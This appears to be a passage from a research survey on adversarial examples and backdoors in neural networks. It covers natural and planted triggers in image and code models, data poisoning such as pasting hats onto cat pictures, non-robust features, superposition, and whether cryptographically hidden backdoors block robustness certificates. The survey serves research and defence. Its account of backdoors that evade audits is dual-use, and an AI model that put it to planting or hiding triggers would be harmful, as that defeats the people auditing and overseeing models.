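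Follow-up work on code models supports the main finding and shows its limits. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable names that act as triggers, in 44 combinations of model, task and target. On the task of detecting defects in code, these names changed 62% and 74% of the UniXcoder model's answers, depending on the direction, but only 3% and 10% of CodeT5's. When the models wrote text or code, the rates were mostly below 10%. Planted triggers changed close to 100% of answers on the defect task.

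Some of these triggers are ordinary words. In one code search for a function that reads credentials from a file, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure snippet from sixth place to second. The name "filename" occurs in 3.7% of the Python training examples. Another trigger, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", does not look like something a model learned from its data, and the word "Choice" never occurs in the dataset for that task.

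This complicates the distinction that Chen and colleagues draw between natural triggers and universal adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single small change that, added to most inputs, makes a network misclassify them. According to Chen and colleagues, it exploits the model's sensitivity and need not correspond to anything meaningful, whereas a natural trigger is a feature of the data that the model has learned as a shortcut. Tao and colleagues instead distinguish the two by saying that their triggers can be visible and steer inputs to a chosen label, while a universal perturbation must be nearly invisible and has no particular target.

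Researchers find both learned triggers and universal perturbations by optimisation, and both can come from the data, so neither criterion distinguishes them by origin. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem about trained ReLU networks, the perturbation that works on every example is a weighted sum of the training examples.

Poisoned networks also respond to triggers that the attacker did not plant. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) poisoned image classifiers with four known attacks, then applied defences that reduced the planted trigger's success rate to chance. Other patterns still made the classifiers output the target label more than 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the planted trigger can find such patterns with an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at that label. Abad and colleagues argue that these patterns use the same backdoor, because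 they push the network's internal activity in the same direction as the planted trigger does.

That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the direction mainly raises the target label's score, and any successful attack towards that label would probably move along it to some extent. Either way, a poisoned trigger is far less exclusive than a signature. Kaneko's theorem compares the model with its rule only on the distribution $D$, and training on labels from $D$ does not guarantee that the model ignores everything else.

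### Planted triggers and natural features

If clean data produce triggers, it is unclear how to search for planted ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that planted triggers cannot be distinguished from natural ones without assumptions about the data. They demonstrate this by pasting hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet. The labels remain correct and the pictures are fairly plausible, but a hat on another animal then pushes the trained model towards "cat".

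Their second example requires no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a standard ImageNet model likely to predict "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in the dataset. Other researchers had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker can use these features in the same way as a planted trigger.

"Indistinguishable" has a different meaning here than in the cryptographic theorems, where a difference exists but is computationally hard to find. An attacker and an honest photographer could have produced exactly the same collection of cats in hats, and even unlimited computing time could not reveal which of them did. A detector therefore has to assume something about what clean data or attacks look like. Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences do this, often without stating it. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate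 cluster inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it.

Their own assumption is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average score on examples with a certain feature when $k$ other examples with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

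the improvement from one more example. Pictures of a rare dog breed make a strong feature because each one helps a lot with the others, while "sky" is weak. A backdoor has to be strong at some point, since a model without poisoned examples ignores the trigger and a model with all of them obeys it.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this in eight poisoning set-ups on CIFAR-10. In each, they trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training example affects the models' answers on the others. In seven set-ups, the poisoned examples had higher estimated strength than clean ones in 97% to 99.9% of comparisons. In the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the figure was only 61%. Each model was trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero.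 Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99%.

That check uses the true list of poisoned examples. A real detector has to work out which examples belong together, and the researchers' detector ranked poisoned examples above clean ones in 74% to 96% of comparisons. This was accurate enough to stop the attacks. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples (10% of the data, or 20% in one set-up) and trained again. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger, which had been between 11% and 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two to three percentage points.

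The assumption defines a backdoor by its effect, regardless of its origin. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, the method would flag the natural one first. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would also be the better trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. They found that models develop exploitable triggers from misleading shortcuts in the data, such as a link between cows and grass, which makes it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

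This is an obstacle to audits, the subject of claim (c), that is separate from cryptography, and it also affects Kaneko's second assumption. A defender who must label triggers can do so easily when the backdoor produces a fixed hostile sentence. When the backdoor only produces a wrong label, the defender must first decide whether a picture containing a tennis ball counts as an attack or an ordinary mistake.

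### From trigger rules to adversarial examples

The experiments on clean models support a modest version of claim (b), that honest networks contain the same weaknesses as backdoored ones. Honest networks contain triggers similar to those planted by poisoning, although the natural ones are often weaker. Ordinary optimisation on a fairly small number of examples finds these triggers, so they are not hidden in the cryptographic sense.

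Kaneko's theorem does not by itself imply this, because in honest training no label marks an input as a trigger, so the data contain no trigger rule for the defender to recover. The idea of retraining is still useful. Anyone with the same data and training procedure can train another network, and any weakness that the data reliably cause will appear in it too. Triggers transfer between architectures, which is evidence that such weaknesses exist.

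However, a rerun of training starts from different random weights. The colliding pairs that Bogdanov and colleagues study depend on a frozen random first layer, so a second network would have different pairs that are just as hard to find. Direct edits to the weights can also add a check that a network would not learn from any amount of data.

The theorem also does not cover many natural adversarial examples. Random networks have them before any training. In trained networks, an altered input often looks unlike anything in the training set, so the output depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm as well as the labels. For example, gradient flow can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the same labels. Proofs about trigger rules cannot settle how much of the fragility of real networks comes from the data, for instance from non-robust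 features, which are faint patterns that do predict the label.

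## Experiments on why ordinarily trained networks are fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pictures that look mislabeled to people, and the networks still learned to classify ordinary pictures. The result made non-robust features one of the most widely accepted explanations of natural vulnerability.

In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

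$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.02 brighter in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A person would not notice this pattern, and a single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all pixels divided by 100 has a mean of $+2$ or $-2$ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker can shift every pixel by 0.04, which a person would not notice either. This changes the mean from $+2$ to $-2$, and the sign is then wrong about 98% of the time.

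To look for such features in real data, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled each altered picture with its new class and trained a fresh network on the altered set. The fresh network correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

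In a harder version, the new class was always the next one on the list, so every dog received the label "frog". A network that relied on ears and tails would label test pictures of dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The fresh network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations. This means the faint patterns that pushed the first network towards "frog" also occur in real pictures of frogs.

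The reverse experiment tries to remove these patterns. The researchers started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The rebuilt picture should contain mainly the features this robust network uses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and obtained the accuracies below. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so "8/255" means no value changes by more than eight levels.

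| Training | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to 3/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Changing only the data makes the network much more robust to very small perturbations, so the data are a cause of the fragility. But the gain disappears at 8/255, the usual perturbation size in CIFAR-10 benchmarks.

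### Shared patterns and isolated errors

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that some of the fresh network's accuracy might come from faint traces of human-recognisable features in the perturbations. Goh found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a run with random labels. But leakage is a poor explanation for the accuracy with shifted labels, because the strong visible features in that version all indicate the wrong class, and a network that could learn from faint visible traces should have learned the strong features first.

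Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning. The method looks for a change that fools one network $f$ into giving the target label $t$ while ten other networks $f_i$, trained from different random starts, keep giving the correct label $y$. It does so by minimising

$$L(f, x', t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i} L(f_i, x', y),$$

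where $L$ is the usual training loss and $x'$ must stay close to the original picture. The resulting pictures fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary gradient attack (99.6%). But they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the new kind of adversarial example gave 75.9% of ordinary test pictures the next label on the list, as one would expect if it had learned only the visible features. It labelled only 2.5% correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on standard adversarial examples in the same set-up.

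Such errors can arise even when the data contain no brittle pattern. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white pictures with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a simple linear classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 examples until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

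Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had claimed only that useful but brittle patterns account for part of the problem, in which case removing the errors would not solve it. They also take Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, because the adversarial examples that fail to transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing.

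Moving every label in the shifted-label experiment back by one place produces correctly labeled pictures with imperceptible changes. Nakkiran points out that a network trained on them must give the previous class on the list 43.7% of the time. Someone poisoning the training data could therefore make a network confuse classes without adding a visible trigger or changing any labels, using patterns already in the clean data.

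Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same procedure but different random starts, and averaged the four outputs. They scored each perturbation by how far it moved this average, relative to the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the other networks also treat the altered picture as a different object, while a score near 0 means the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

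The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The attack used 100 gradient steps. The researchers tried larger changes on the adversarially trained network because small ones rarely fool it. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours networks whose performance barely changes when their weights change.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
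|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

Very weak attacks on an ordinarily trained network mostly exploit bugs, while attacks at 8/255 almost never do. After adversarial training, a high share of successful attacks exploit bugs, but far fewer attacks succeed, so the high share does not mean that adversarial training creates bugs. At 5/255, bugs account for errors on roughly 14% of all test pictures after ordinary training and 4% after adversarial training.

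The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods, which is good evidence that they have different causes. Sharpness-aware minimisation removes many bugs, but altering the features that networks share still takes a change of about 0.013 of the brightness range, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raises the required change to 0.051.

The score rests on the assumption that networks trained in the same way learn the same patterns from the data. If only one of five networks learned a real but rare pattern, the method would misclassify it as a bug. A separate check makes the distinction between bugs and real patterns more credible. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the network, but it correctly classified 86% of those designed not to transfer.

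The shared patterns may not be properties of the data alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on pictures rebuilt from a standard classifier, using methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts or removing noise. They tested how well a simple classifier could use what each method had learned. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the noise-removal method reached only 14% of its accuracy with natural pictures, while ordinary training with labels reached 65% of its own. With pictures rebuilt from a robust classifier, the figures were 86% and 88%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between learning methods.

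Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The experiment's design somewhat favours this conclusion, because the researchers extracted the features from a network trained with labels. But the robust features came from the same network and still carried over to other ways of learning. Non-robust features therefore seem to depend on both the data and the training objective, which fits the theorems in which gradient training produces a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the data.

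The two groups disagree about why training on rebuilt pictures gives so little robustness at 8/255. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that data are not the only source of fragility. Crawford and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of successful attacks on a network trained this way score below 0.1, so most exploit shared patterns. They think rebuilding the pictures fails to remove the brittle patterns, and the network learns them again during ordinary training.

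### Features packed into too few dimensions

Non-robust features explain what a network learns, but not how a small change to the input spreads through it. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, such as one that becomes active when a picture contains fur. If there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

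$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $h$ is the internal activity, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The sum is interference from the other features.

Suppose that 400 features share 100 dimensions, so that two directions typically overlap by about ±0.1. If an ordinary input activates ten features with strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference in the reading of another feature is about 0.3. An attacker can instead change all 400 features by 0.05 each, choosing every sign so that the contributions add up. The reading then changes by about $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2$, although the combined length of the changes is only 1. The arithmetic resembles that of the linear classifier at the start, with features in place of pixels.

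Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each one is rarely active, so the experimenters could control superposition by changing the data. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and one fragile network had about twice as much interference between features as its robust counterpart.

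These experiments show causation in both directions, with two complications. Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the network, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make attacks harder. Vulnerability also dropped temporarily when the networks' features formed opposite pairs, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as how tightly they are packed.

Nobody knows how to directly set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that had received adversarial training of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's activity using a few active features at a time, and found that the activity of the more robust versions was easier to reconstruct. They interpret this as less superposition. The experiment shows that adversarial training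 changes the network's representation, but it does not show that superposition made the original network fragile. The measure is also indirect, since activity might be easier to reconstruct because it is less varied.

Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean ones did. In the last stage of ResNet18, a multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, as we would expect from interference. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

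Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same small networks to connect superposition with non-robust features. The data contained 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Ordinarily trained networks kept every feature at two of those levels. With fewer features to represent, the adversarially trained networks had less superposition.

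The design makes this outcome very likely. The attacker may change an input by a tenth of its average length. At the highest sparsity in the study, this is about 0.9, while the value of an active weak feature is only about 0.19. The attacker can therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so a network gains little by representing it. The study confirms that the mechanism works, but it remains untested whether adversarial training has the same effect on image classifiers.

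The most direct causal test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input contains several numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A network must squeeze this information through $m$ dimensions. The best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ can be written down in advance:

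$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that the network uses for the two classes. Attacks found by following gradients matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers made $m$ equal to the number of classes, so that the directions no longer had to overlap, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial example.

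Experiments on the same task also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, the class directions could settle into many arrangements, and attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When the researchers made certain pairs of inputs occur together, 33% of attacks transferred. When the correlations fixed the order of all the classes, networks with different random starts arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Because the researchers changed only the correlations in the data, these results are causal evidence that structure in the data can make attacks transfer.

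The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, another common type of image network. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another, such as "truck" to "car", would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but fell to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

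An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has hundreds of dimensions for its ten classes. In such a network, without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14, and it rose to 0.79 only when strong regularisation pushed the activity into a handful of dimensions. Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on the wide network, even though that network is also fragile. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain more, but the researchers did not measure them in these experiments. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

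### The region a network assigns to a concept

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the input space instead of the network's internal activity. They consider all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the number of directions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio

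$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. A cloud of points that varies equally in three directions and not at all in the others has $d = 3$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. A standard network's region for each class has a dimension of about 3,060, whereas the natural pictures of a class have a dimension of only about 10 by the same measure and 20 by another. Most samples from the region look like noise. The same happens with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its region for "a photo of a bedroom" has more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, and its region for a meaningless string of letters has about as many.

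The researchers argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every image. In a simplified model, the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space. Each of the $D-d$ missing directions adds $1/6$ to the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension, so higher dimension does cause fragility in this model.

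For real networks, the evidence is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension that lay farther from random images. The regions of the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. Some of these networks' lowest-dimensional regions, such as those for horses and dogs, yielded samples that people could recognise.

Fragility could also be the cause of high dimension. If small changes easily sway a network, the search can stop close to the noise where it began, and the samples will then vary in nearly as many directions as noise does. The fixed 90% confidence threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on test pictures they classify correctly. To test whether high dimension causes fragility, an experiment would have to lower the dimension by some means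 other than adversarial training and see whether robustness improved.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) intervene on geometry inside the network. They train one layer at a time and control how far apart the classes lie relative to the spread within each class. Their networks withstand noise and a one-step attack better than conventionally trained ones on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. But one-step attacks are weak. The method also changes the whole training procedure as well as the geometry, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

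### What a cryptographic cause would predict

If natural fragility came from secrets in a network that nobody can find efficiently, like those in the backdoor constructions, attacks by outsiders would fail. An adversarial example for one network would rarely work on another with different random weights, because each network would have its own secret. Adversarial training would not help, because it needs adversarial examples to train on.

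Natural adversarial examples differ in all these respects. In Nakkiran's tests, ten gradient steps fooled a network on more than 99% of pictures. Between 52% and 83% of these attacks also worked on a newly trained network, depending on how the attack measured the size of a change. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%. Adversarial bugs are specific to one network, as secrets are, but they are easy to find with gradients, and a slight rotation or crop usually undoes them.

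This is strong evidence that hidden weaknesses of the kind in claim (b) are not what makes ordinary networks easy to fool. It does not rule out such weaknesses in trained networks, because none of these experiments would detect a flaw that no efficient search can find.

Gradient attacks and transfer are evidence against hidden secrets, but not against claim (a), that robust learning is computationally hard. In most of the constructed tasks, the attacker only has to erase the flag that reveals the label, so attacks are easy to find and transfer perfectly. The flag is an extreme case of a non-robust feature, so the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are also compatible with claim (a).

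When training discourages the use of brittle features, efficient learners drop to chance on the constructed tasks but not on CIFAR-10. Much of CIFAR-10 is therefore clearly tractable under such training, though computational hardness could still explain the part that remains unsolved.

### Robust accuracy and computing power

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

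$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In practice, the trainer approximates the inner maximum with about ten gradient steps for every batch of pictures, so each round of training takes roughly nine times as much computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They also found that more computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

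In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record accuracy on adversarially altered pictures to 74%, measured with a standard combination of four attacks. Training their strongest network took 300 million pictures made by image generators and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The best ordinary networks are close to 100% accurate on unaltered pictures.

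To estimate how far this approach could go, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million pictures each and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. When the researchers convert the loss into accuracy, the curve levels off near 90%.

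People reach about the same level. In a small study, participants gave the original label to roughly 90% of the pictures that the attacks had altered. The other pictures no longer fitted their labels. For example, people disagreed that one altered image of a horse still showed a horse. The record is therefore about 16 percentage points below human performance, compared with 26 below a perfect score.

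Closing that gap with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They extrapolated the formula to about a billion times the computing power of their largest run, so the estimate could be far off.

A defender of the computational explanation could reply that a task requiring $10^{30}$ operations is intractable in practice. Humans classify robustly, so a robust classifier exists and a brain can run it. If finding one from data takes that many operations, the situation looks like hypothesis 3, in which the right classifier exists but finding it takes more computation than any learner has.

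Several results make this reply less convincing. Robust accuracy improves gradually with computing power, whereas a learner facing a pseudorandom function gains nothing until it has essentially found the key. The computation required also depends heavily on the method. Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed the previous record with 20% less training computation and 70% less computation per prediction by choosing a better balance between network size and data. More realistic training images also helped. Better methods would not move a barrier inherent in the task, though they could keep improving results for some time before reaching it.

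A weaker version of the reply is still possible. Photographs might combine many patterns that are easy to learn robustly with a few that are hard, and steady progress on the easy ones would hide the difficulty of the rest. CIFAR-10 can't be used to test this, because computational hardness concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and all CIFAR-10 images are the same size. A better test would measure how much computation is needed to reach human-level robustness as the number of pixels or classes increases. Exponential growth across very different training methods would be evidence of a computational barrier, while moderate growth would suggest that current methods are just inefficient.

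### Language models

Language models show some of the same signs of fragility. Tao, Chen and their colleagues used ordinary optimisation to find natural triggers for them, although how well these triggers worked varied greatly between models. In models that also process images, the altered tank picture shows that the image component is vulnerable to adversarial changes too.

The language model Llama 3 8B also meets the conditions for superposition. Stevinson and colleagues note that it chooses among more than 128,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) using only 4,096 internal dimensions. They did not test whether interference between those tokens makes the model vulnerable.

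Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that for any next token, exponentially many meaningless sequences lead a model to predict it with high probability. These sequences would be the counterpart of the noise images that a classifier confidently labels as cats. In 2024, Yamamura and Ganguli used sequences of this kind to make language models give better grades, which fits the conjecture. But nobody in this line of work has measured the dimension of the region that such sequences occupy.

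Comparing adversarial training across the two fields is harder. Training a large language model is already expensive, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that making such models robust is practical. Open-ended text also has no direct equivalent of robust accuracy, because a prompt can have many correct answers and a small change in its wording can legitimately change which answers are correct.

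## Certification and repair when the origin of a weakness is unknown

A customer who finds a model fragile may not be able to tell whether someone planted the weakness or ordinary training produced it. Often the customer doesn't need to know, because a proof that no small change to an input can alter its label would rule out both kinds of adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a major obstacle to such proofs, and their argument is the main support for claim (c), that planted backdoors limit what an audit can show.

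Goldwasser and colleagues argue that if a trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable relative to a robust training algorithm, no efficient test can tell that algorithm's classifiers from fragile ones. They add that the reasoning applies to any robust training algorithm developed in the future. The conditional is correct, but whether its premise is true depends on what the auditor can see.

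If one-way functions exist, the signature construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, whatever algorithm trained it, that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot efficiently detect. No efficient series of queries can therefore establish that the delivered classifier is robust. If the auditor has the weights, the existing proofs of undetectability cover only a few types of network, and for some training algorithms no undetectable backdoor can exist.

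### What a checkable certificate rules out

Suppose an efficient checker can certify the robustness of honestly trained models. The checker takes the weights, an input $x$ and a radius $r$, and accepts only if no change to $x$ of length up to $r$ alters the model's label for it. It may fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

Let $p$ be the share of ordinary inputs that the checker accepts on an honest model. Suppose that the key holder of a backdoored model can flip the labels of a share $q$ of these inputs with changes no longer than $r$. The checker cannot accept any of them, so it accepts at most a share $1-q$. Running it on a random input therefore distinguishes the two models with an advantage of at least

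$$p - (1-q) = p + q - 1.$$

White-box undetectability requires this advantage to be negligible, so $q$ cannot noticeably exceed $1-p$. If the checker certifies every input of an honest model, a white-box undetectable backdoor can work within the certified radius on at most a negligible share of inputs. If the checker certifies 80% of inputs, such a backdoor can work within that radius on at most about 20%.

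The customer can also run the checker on each input as it arrives. In the loan example, the bank sees only the altered application $x'$, not the original $x$. But if the two are within $r$ of each other and have different labels, the checker cannot accept $x'$ either. The bank could send every uncertified application to a human reviewer.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks that come with certificates of this kind. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input a distance $t$ never moves the output by more than $Lt$. When a classifier picks the class with the highest score, its label stays the same under every perturbation of Euclidean length below

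$$\frac{F_1(x) - F_2(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the highest and second-highest scores. With scores of 2.1 and 1.4 and $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.49.

One run of the network gives the scores, and the customer can bound $L$ by multiplying the layers' constants. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of 3, the product is about 59,000, and the certified radius is practically zero. Specialised networks keep every layer's constant at 1, for example by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. A customer can check this from the weights without trusting the trainer.

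Deciding exactly whether a general ReLU network is robust at an input is NP-complete, and adversarial training produces no certificates. If a checker rarely certifies even the honest model, its failure to certify a backdoored one does not reveal the backdoor. Undetectable backdoors may therefore be a real obstacle to certifying such networks, although existing proofs of white-box undetectability do not cover ordinary adversarial training of deep networks.

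The signature backdoor shows how a certificate excludes a planted weakness. A trainer could hide a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of 512 pixel values. Writing it would change about 256 of them by 1/255 each, an L2 distance of only 0.06. But a network that checks signatures must classify the input differently if a single bit is wrong. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can do this only if its two highest scores are almost tied, which makes its certified radius almost zero.

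In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this type with up to two billion weights and obtained better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on several standard benchmarks. The table gives results for their largest models. The last column applies the limit derived above, counting only pictures the network both labels correctly and certifies.

| Dataset | Certified radius | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified | Largest share an undetectable backdoor could affect |
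|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 77.6% |

These radii are small. A change of length 0.42, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by about two brightness levels out of 255. The usual benchmark attack can alter every value by up to eight levels, which gives a length of up to 1.74.

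A certificate also establishes only that a label is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong at an input, and the certificate then guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret list of favoured people. If the detector clears every return close to theirs, a checker can certify those decisions. This backdoor does not depend on small changes to the input, so the limit on $q$ does not apply to it.

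### Certified output layers

The random-features backdoor remains undetectable even if the trainer fits the output weights with a method that certifies robustness. Such a certificate covers only the output layer, so this is consistent with the limit. If the layer's weight vector has length 1 and the score is 3, no change to the features shorter than 3 can flip the label. The key reverses the sign of every feature, which moves the feature vector by twice its own length, or about 45 for a network with 1,000 features. The certificate is correct, but it does not limit how far the features can move when the input changes slightly.

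A certificate for the whole network would have to cover the first layer, which stretches distances. With $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than the number of coordinates, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is at least about $2\pi\sqrt{m}$. The score is typically no larger than $\sqrt{m/2}$, so the certified radius is at most about 0.11, however many features the network has. For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the key in the earlier example is about 6.3 long, far outside that radius.

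### Averaging over noise

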